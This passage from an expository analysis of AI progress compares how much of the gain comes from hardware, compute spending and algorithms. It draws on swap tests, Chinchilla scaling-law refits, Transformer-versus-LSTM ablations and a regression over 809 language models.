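Hernandez and Brown's own experiment is the closest of these tests to modern AI. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks by recognising objects in photographs far better than earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet and a series of later designs, and counted the FLOP each model had used when it first reached AlexNet's level of accuracy. To reach that level, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the images. Counting FLOP takes the speed of the machine out of the comparison.

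EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much calculation per pass. Algorithmic efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months over seven years, while Moore's law would have made the calculation 11 times cheaper in that time.

The factor of 44 depends partly on choices about training. AlexNet had come within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing the size of the later models' adjustments during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

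The 44-fold figure may also be too low, because it measures the fall in compute needed for an existing ability and leaves out the work that first made the ability possible. The 149 unsolved integer problems raised the same issue. Gains were faster on other tasks, with a 61-fold reduction for one translation benchmark in three years. Hernandez and Brown say it is unclear how far their rates apply elsewhere, which matters when forecasters borrow the 16-month figure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates efficiency gains for text, likewise notes that some fields stagnate while others improve rapidly.

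Speed-ups multiply, so logarithms give the share of each factor, as they did for chips and spending.

| Test | Period | Hardware | Software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (Koch and colleagues) | c. 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 58% |
| Integer programming (Koch and colleagues) | c. 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 43% |
| Integer programming (*Best Subset Selection*) | 1991–2013 | 320,000× | 580,000× | 49% |
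| Image classifiers (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 11× | 44× | 39% |
| Stockfish (Hippke) | 2013–2021 | 8× | 32× | 38% |

Only the hardware gains in the first two rows and the last row were measured on real processors. Still, hardware and software contributed similar amounts in every row.

These shares compare one computer with another, but AI developers also bought far more computers. Hernandez and Brown make a rough calculation for the largest AI experiments, whose training compute grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Algorithmic efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, or 6.9 orders of magnitude. Moore's law accounts for only about 0.9 of these, better algorithms for 1.4, and larger budgets and spreading the work over more chips for the remaining 4.6. On these figures, denser transistors supplied about 13 percent of the growth in effective compute,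 compared with hardware's share of 40 or 50 percent in single-machine tests.

### Why steady gains need exponential compute

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied how performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration rises with compute. They found that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in compute in each field.

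A study of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so each doubling went with about 73 points, enough to turn an even match into a 60 percent score. At that rate, a program gains about 36 points a year if compute doubles every two years, and a gain of 1,000 points takes about 14,000 times the compute.

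The way chess programs work explains much of this. A program looks ahead through the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on. If there are ten options at every turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and six turns means a million. Each further turn multiplies the computation by ten. Weather models have a similar problem, because halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute. Ten times the compute reduced the error of three-day temperature forecasts by only a third of a degree Fahrenheit. In Go, the same increase added 246 Elo points. In protein folding, it added 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, though that figure comes from only five systems.

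Whether such returns count as poor depends partly on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, and a lead of 242 points means odds of about four to one. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four, which sounds better than "linear progress". Temperature scales are not logarithmic, so gains measured in degrees can't be reinterpreted this way.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains from 49 percent of the variation in performance in Go to 94 percent in one of the weather series. For chess the figure is 88 percent, which leaves 12 percent for everything else, including better algorithms. That is hard to reconcile with Hippke's result that software contributed more than hardware between 2013 and 2021. Most likely, programs and computers improved together, and a regression that includes only compute counts the effects of both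 as the effect of compute. Thompson and colleagues say that compute's share includes the changes in algorithms needed to harness it. They defend a causal reading by arguing that engineers test whether extra compute helps before they buy it, and that organisations have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for it. Both arguments are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't establish how much of the improvement it caused.

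Hippke's 2021 data also suggest that the 73 points per doubling depended on new software. With Stockfish 8 held fixed, halving the compute lowered its rating by 14 points at the highest speed and 335 at the lowest. A single program gains less from each doubling once it has plenty of compute. The long-run average probably stayed that high because programmers kept writing programs that could use the next doubling.

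### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Two essays give different reasons why some methods win. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that programs with a lot of built-in human knowledge do well for a while, then lose to general methods, such as search and learning, that improve as compute grows. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if other ideas were just as good. Promising research can then look like a failure for years because the machine it needs doesn't exist.

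Hippke takes Sutton to mean that growth in compute matters by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two at most. The swap tests contradict that reading, with software factors of 32, 44 and 50. But Sutton's main claim, that the algorithms that win are the ones that make the best use of growing compute, fits the data fairly well. In both SAT solving and Go, the better software was also better at using compute. Knuth's newer SAT method gained far more from a fast machine than the method it replaced did. Go programs improved sharply in 2006 through a new form of search, and two years later one such program was running on supercomputers.

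There is also good evidence for Hooker's claim. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT competition, solved more problems than any other solver on the 2019 server, but on the 1999 PC it solved the fewest of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware is part of the reason. Neural-network chess programs can beat classical ones on modern machines, but Hippke found that they lose more strength on old processors. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. Its designers were interested in networks with few connections, but they built it to run as dense tables of numbers because existing chips handled those well.

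Planning software shows how long a mismatch between programs and hardware can last. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used GPUs as of 2020, because GPUs suit dense tables and the tables in planning problems are mostly zeros. *GPU-Accelerated Primal Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming* (Çördük, Sielski and colleagues, 2025), based on work at Nvidia, has since adapted several methods to GPUs and found workable, though not necessarily optimal, solutions to 221 problems in a standard collection. A solver from 2020 would gain nothing from the GPU, so anyone who repeated the swap test with one would have to count the whole gain as software.

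The two accounts are compatible. A method that improves with compute has to run on the chips people can buy, so which method wins under Sutton's rule depends partly on Hooker's lottery. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that manufacturers now optimise chips for transformers, the network design behind most language models, so alternatives such as text diffusion may lack efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence chip design too, for instance by writing software for hardware that isn't yet common, which creates a market for it. Swap tests can't settle how much the lottery has held back progress, because they compare programs that succeeded, and an idea that failed for lack of a suitable chip left no program to test.

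### What a swap test leaves out

A new program may run well on an old machine even though nobody could have discovered it there. EfficientNet came partly from architecture search, in which a computer tries many candidate designs. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, so the 44-fold gain leaves out the compute used for the search. Stockfish's developers play thousands of very fast games to test whether a small code change helps, and cheaper compute lets them test more changes. In a swap test, all of this counts as software progress. If much of it depended on hardware, hardware explains more of the history than the table of shares suggests, and progress in algorithms would slow if compute stopped growing.

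Some improvements owed much less to new machines. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a new version of an integer-programming solver that was almost ten times faster than its predecessor. Much of the gain came from cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones. The mathematician Ralph Gomory had published a method for generating them in 1958, and the chart of the solver's progress labels the jump as the mining of a theoretical backlog. Both kinds of case are too common to ignore, and the swap tests cannot be used to estimate their proportions.

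The tested tasks are also unusually well defined. Chess, SAT and integer programming have fixed rules and exact scores, and researchers have worked on them for decades. Grace expects qualities that are easy to measure to improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements as targets. General ability is harder to test this way. AlexNet can't write a computer program at any speed, so no hardware speedup would bring it level with a modern language model. These tests found an even split between hardware and software on narrow tasks in earlier decades, and their newest program dates from 2021.

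## Controlled training runs: what more compute buys, and when better methods need it

Running an old language model on a faster machine doesn't make it more capable, so researchers have to train new models from scratch to find out what difference more compute would have made. They can then change one input, such as the number of parameters, and hold everything else constant, which makes it much easier to tell what caused an improvement. Nobody trains hundreds of frontier models for an experiment, so the results come from small models, and most of the disagreement is about how far those results carry over to large ones.

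### How researchers fit a scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022. They trained more than 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, then fitted a formula for the final loss L:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. With α at 0.34, each doubling of the number of parameters removes 21 percent of what remains of the second term.

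*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes fitting the five constants with a program that starts from trial values, predicts the loss of every run, and adjusts the values to shrink the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses. Large errors count in proportion to their size rather than its square, so a few odd runs can't dominate the result. Because the search can get stuck on a poor solution, the program repeats it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best fit.

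Even so, the original fit was flawed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (loss that always remains) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A (parameter term) | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α (parameter exponent) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
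| B (data term) | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β (data exponent) | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Hoffmann's program averaged the mismatch over all runs instead of summing it, which made the remaining improvements look negligible, so the search stopped too early. The early stop explains why the original margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify them. Hoffmann's paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run. Besiroglu and colleagues' own value for B is still very uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293, because a higher B and a higher β largely cancel out over the range of the data.

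### What ten times the compute buys

Training compute is C = 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Making the model 1 percent larger lowers the parameter term by about α percent, and cutting the data by 1 percent raises the data term by about β percent. The split is best when these two effects cancel:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting both back into the formula gives

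reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the refitted constants, the exponent is −0.178, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent (10^(−0.178) ≈ 0.66). The original constants give an exponent of −0.155 and a cut of 30 percent.

Under the refitted formula, the best use of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP is to train a model with 73 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible part by a third, to 0.104, but the total by less than 3 percent, to 1.921. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. If training compute grows 5× a year, the reducible loss falls by about 25 percent a year. If developers never raised their spending and relied only on the 1.49× annual improvement in price-performance, it would fall by about 7 percent a year.

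These percentages depend on the text and on how developers split it into tokens, so the rate at which loss falls with compute is much less certain than the finding that it falls smoothly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of −0.093 for a modern design, which means that ten times the compute removes only 19 percent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. It also cites exponents between −0.092 and −0.106 from experiments by Porian and colleagues that used the same tokens but slightly different data.

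### What Kaplan and colleagues got wrong

Hoffmann's experiment overturned advice that developers had followed for two years. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. Under their rule, model size N grows as C^0.73 and training text D as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for ten times the compute, and that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020.

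DeepMind tested the new rule against Gopher, a model it had already trained with 280 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better and, because it was smaller, took less compute to run. The refitted formula implies that a model with a good balance of parameters and training tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute.

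Researchers have found several reasons for Kaplan's error. The models were small, and the parameter counts left out the embedding, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. The embedding makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a big one, so leaving it out changes the slope of the fitted line. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, showed how sensitive the slope is to parameter counts. When they added or subtracted the same number of parameters, up to 40 million, for every model in Hoffmann's data, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Kaplan and colleagues also started every run with a warm-up period of fixed length, which takes up too much of a short run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a different reason: Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training runs instead of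 from finished ones.

Hoffmann's rule has held up better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15 percent from those given by a standard formula, but correcting them leaves the best ratio at about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. However, this ratio is best only for minimising loss with a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text.

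Kaplan's mistake wasted a larger share of compute as training runs grew. Researchers measure this with the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs for the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the gain from Hoffmann's proportions at 1.75× for models on the scale of GPT-2 (2019) and 4× for models on the scale of Google's PaLM (2022). Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain using Hoffmann's rounded constants. The table compares its results with those from the refitted constants.

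| Training compute | Gain with Hoffmann's constants | Gain with refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× | 2.2× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× | 7.8× |

The better constants cut the gain by more than half for the largest runs, but the gain still grows with compute. A developer in 2020 with a small budget would have gained almost nothing from knowing the right proportions.

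### From lower loss to useful ability

Most tokens are easy to predict, so a model can get much better at the few that matter to a user, such as the digits of an answer, while its average loss barely changes.

How a benchmark score responds to lower loss depends partly on how the benchmark awards points. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task 1 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 12 percent at 90 percent per step, 36 percent at 95, and 82 percent at 99. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then shoots up. The score would rise smoothly if the benchmark gave credit for each correct step, as would the average score on many short questions of varying difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models* includes sudden jumps of this kind, called emergent abilities, among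 the phenomena that test the limits of scaling laws, along with inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that the link between loss and benchmark scores can fail even on easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han trained models with methods and text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored them on ten benchmarks. In the largest runs, the methods used for a model called NeoX produced a lower loss than GPT-2's methods on the same text but also a lower benchmark score, which Patel and Han think may be due to noise in the scores. The Pile, a text collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, produced worse scores than the older and much smaller collection of web pages used for GPT-2. Learning to predict patents probably did little to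 help the models answer questions in ordinary English.

A developer who keeps the data and method fixed can forecast a larger model's loss quite well, and its average score on many easy questions somewhat less well. Forecasting when a model will first complete a long task is much harder, because small errors in the estimated success rate per step compound over many steps. Loss is also of little use for comparing models trained on different text, since some text is easier to predict.

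### Removing one method at a time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated, from statistics on hundreds of published models, that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions account for that gain. They took a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

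| Component | What it does | Gain from the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Sets the size of each parameter's adjustments | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | Shapes each layer's output | 1.17× |
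| Learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | under 1.05× |

They then compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before 2017. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the gains from the individual changes, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, predicts 21.7 times. Similarly, reverting four newer components of the Transformer at once made it only 1.33 times less efficient, rather than the predicted 3.55 times.

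A likely reason is that components from the same period suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern network does more damage than the part's age alone would explain. The size of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison, though. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, reverting the four components reduced efficiency by a factor of 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction, while the advantage over the LSTM fell to a factor of 5.9. With either method, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will probably overestimate total progress.

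Some methods were too hard to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. These put the gain at about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3× for better training text and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, which falls short of 22,000× by a factor of about 290.

### A gap that widens with compute

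To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The fitted curves were

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the LSTM's compute must grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gap by about 2.4. Extrapolating to the larger models of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

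The newer components of the Transformer, by contrast, give about the same benefit at every scale. A version without them had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern Transformer's −0.093. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's proportions dominate the result when Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

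| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the gain, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and newer components | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The statistical estimate of 22,000× is 6.5 times the entire reconstructed gain, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, smaller inventions or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

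### Why compute and algorithms don't add up

The concept of effective compute assumes that a method is equally efficient in small and large runs. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, that assumption is false, and progress can't be neatly divided between compute and better methods. The fitted curves give the following reducible losses, with the right-hand column extrapolated.

| | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
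|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.26 | 0.78 |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right cuts the loss by a factor of 3.7. Compute accounts for 59 percent of that improvement on a log scale if it grows before the method changes, and 82 percent if it grows afterwards. Part of the gain in SAT solvers likewise appeared only when new programs ran on new machines.

The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow 63 percent a year, because the gap between the two widens with scale. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would not grow at all. An analyst who used the LSTM as the reference would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hadn't changed.

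With compute held constant, progress looks much slower. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods together may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, written by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. In those figures, efficiency rose about 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 when compute grew as it actually did, but only 155× with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155× comes from the Transformer alone.

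Part of what analysts call algorithmic progress therefore comes from applying ever more compute to the Transformer, an idea from 2017. Only about a quarter of the growth in compute came from better chips, so most of this effect is due to spending. But the same compute would have achieved much less without the Transformer, so it would be arbitrary to give hardware either all or none of the credit for the joint gain.

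Compute also affects which methods researchers discover. A researcher who tests a scale-dependent method on small models will see a small benefit and may drop it. Kaplan's error mattered little until training runs became large, and finding it took hundreds of expensive runs. Forethought suggests that large runs make scale-dependent methods hard to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have clearly beaten an LSTM at today's scale. More compute can also help researchers rule out methods, since many ideas that help small models don't help large ones.

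### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformers in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP extends the lines by nearly five orders of magnitude, so small errors in slope produce large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the curves must still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if they need not. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is less sensitive to the exponents than the estimate of 3,360×.

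The small models also raise a problem that Kaplan and colleagues ran into, because the embedding makes up much of each model. In the smallest, it stores 32 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, which comes to 1.6 million parameters, or nearly all of the model. In the largest, it still accounts for more than 40 percent. Gundlach and colleagues avoided Kaplan's mistake by measuring FLOP directly instead of inferring it from the parameter count. But a slope from models that consist largely of an embedding might not hold for models that are almost entirely Transformer layers.

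The comparison also rests on a single old baseline, a one-layer LSTM. A two-layer version did worse, and turning off a standard precaution against overfitting improved the result, so the baseline wasn't obviously weak. But people have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have given the LSTM a steeper curve. Similarly, researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study almost closed the gap by choosing better settings.

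Other evidence is mixed. A study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, while several studies of other designs found little change in the scaling exponent. An independent estimate of the Transformer's advantage at around 10¹⁹ FLOP is 20–50×, lower than the 77× that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017. However, they may have underestimated how much other improvements depend on scale. They treat mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute, one reporting 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. The experiments support a widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers over the range they cover, but any figure for the gap in frontier models is close to a guess.

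Data may have mattered more than any of these methods. Patel and Han found that six years of better text collections made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for six years of better methods. Multiplying the two gives 44×, but their combined figure of 1.57× a year comes to only about 15× over six years, so here too the separate gains overstate the total. Patel and Han measured benchmark scores, which rise when the training text resembles the questions, while Gundlach and colleagues measured loss. Careful filtering may also help small models more than large ones, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text and needs far more text overall.

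### The dispute over yearly efficiency figures

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Hoffmann's correction, amount to less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year. He argues that two faster estimates are misleading. One, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and often repeated by forecasters, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. The other is a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving about 4× a year.

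Byrnes bases his objection to the eight-month figure on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. If the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold because developers scale it up, the statistical estimate will include a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though the algorithm did not change. A commenter replied that the statistical method could in principle avoid this by comparing models from different dates that used the same compute. In practice, later models nearly always used more compute, so the data can hardly separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms.

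Byrnes objects that Amodei's figure may count some growth twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and its engineers bring it back to 60. They have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but an outsider sees only that compute grew and utilisation stayed the same. Including both the new chips and the 1.5× gain counts the same growth twice. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, presents this as his best guess about what Amodei meant. Some readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, which could be higher than in earlier years.

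As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2's benchmark results. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6× of this, better learning methods for 5×, better use of the hardware for 2.5× and better data for 8×. On a log scale, hardware would then account for 28 percent of the drop. Because he chose these guesses to multiply to 600, they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it.

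The main objection to his low estimate was that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of methods. One commenter listed more than a dozen others from recent Chinese models, including an optimiser called Muon that may be worth 2× by itself. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the paper covers only the period up to 2023, before these inventions. Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5× to 10× in response to such comments. Gundlach's later *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed, faster than Byrnes's 30 percent but well below Amodei's 4×.

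Anson Ho, the lead author of the eight-month estimate, accepted much of the criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. He agreed that scaling up a few methods probably explains a large part of the measured gains, and that earlier estimates, including his own, had mostly ignored this. But he called the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic. His best guess for all software progress, including better data and post-training, was about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. He also noted that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods whose benefits depend on scale can't explain that, so he considers better data the more likely cause.

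## Comparisons across hundreds of models: how much of the difference compute explains

Researchers can study released models at full scale for little more than the cost of collecting the records, because developers have already paid to train them. They usually use a regression, a formula whose constants a program adjusts to fit the data as closely as possible. A regression can estimate how much scores rise with compute among models of the same date and developer. But it can't account for anything nobody recorded, such as the larger staffs and better training text that developers with more chips tend to have.

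### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with a correction for lucky guesses. The fitted formula is

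log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 80 percent means odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper limit, so a straight line can fit them.

Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scores 50 percent has odds of 1, so its odds rise to 2.2 and its score to 69 percent. A model that scores 90 percent has odds of 9, which rise to about 20. Its score rises only 5 points, to 95 percent, although it gives half as many wrong answers.

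The period term measures the average improvement of all developers over time. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage over small developers, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers differences between models from the same company with the same compute and period. Each term can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. For example, the period term rose by 0.692 between the first period (to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024). Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so a model from the first period needed 7.5 times as much compute as one from the last period to get the same score.

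### Why compute's share is 32 percent or nearly 90

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in performance. The developer explains 14 percent and shared progress about 7 percent, so these three factors leave 47 percent unexplained. Yet Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

The 32 percent is a Shapley value, which comes from a game theory method for dividing credit among factors when the order in which they are added matters. Mertens and colleagues add the factors to the regression in every possible order and average how much each one improves the fit. In the SAT-solver test, hardware got one third or two thirds of the credit depending on whether the machine or the program changed first, so its Shapley share would be one half. The method treats every order equally, but this way of splitting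 the joint gain is still a convention.

The share of variation that compute explains also depends on which models are in the sample. If every model used the same compute, compute would explain none of the variation, however much it helped. Many of the 809 models are customised versions of the same base models, and 770 leaderboard entries derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues gave each version the token count of its base model, so compute can't explain most of the differences between versions in their regression. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45 percent of the variation.

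Differences in compute are far larger at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent, and the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent. GPT-4.5's estimated training compute was about 5,000 times Llama's. The right-hand column below applies each change separately to Llama's score.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds | Score if nothing else had changed |
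|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | 89% |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 47% |
| Developer | +0.3 | 37% |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 11% |
| All together | +2.5 | 85% |

A 5,000-fold increase in compute is 3.7 orders of magnitude, while the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is less than 0.9. Compute therefore accounted for about four fifths of the combined effect of the two. The increase in compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose, but GPT-4.5 performed worse than its compute, date and developer would predict.

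The published frontier shares are 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. They are less informative than the changes in the table because a logarithm of compute has no natural zero, so the shares depend on the chosen starting point. The regression's coefficients reproduce both shares if compute is measured from near 10¹⁸ FLOP, but starting at 10²² FLOP would give about 52 and 81 percent.

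### Weak points in the frontier result

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. The study takes its figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the slope stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1.

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and repeat the analysis without models from that source. DeepSeek V3 is then the best model of the last period, with 73.2 percent, and they report that compute remains the main driver. This check is weaker than it sounds because its numbers are inconsistent. The four listed contributions add up to 1.2, but the listed total is 2.5 and the two scores imply a change of 1.8. The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 also matches a calculation that counts all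 671 billion parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those 37 billion gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would reduce compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5.

The result also depends on which models are used to estimate the slope. Among the major developers' smaller models, ten times the compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds, but among their larger models it adds only 0.47. With the lower slope, the 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7 instead of 2.9, and shared progress is equivalent to a 51-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. Compute would still account for about two thirds of the two factors' combined effect. The slope might be lower for larger models because returns diminish at large scale. It might also be lower because random errors in compute estimates flatten a fitted line, and the estimates are least reliable for large proprietary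 models.

Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the slope changed over time, which would be a sign of methods that work better at scale. The slope rose from 0.64 to about 0.80, but the margin of error is too wide to confirm or rule out the widening gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and Transformers.

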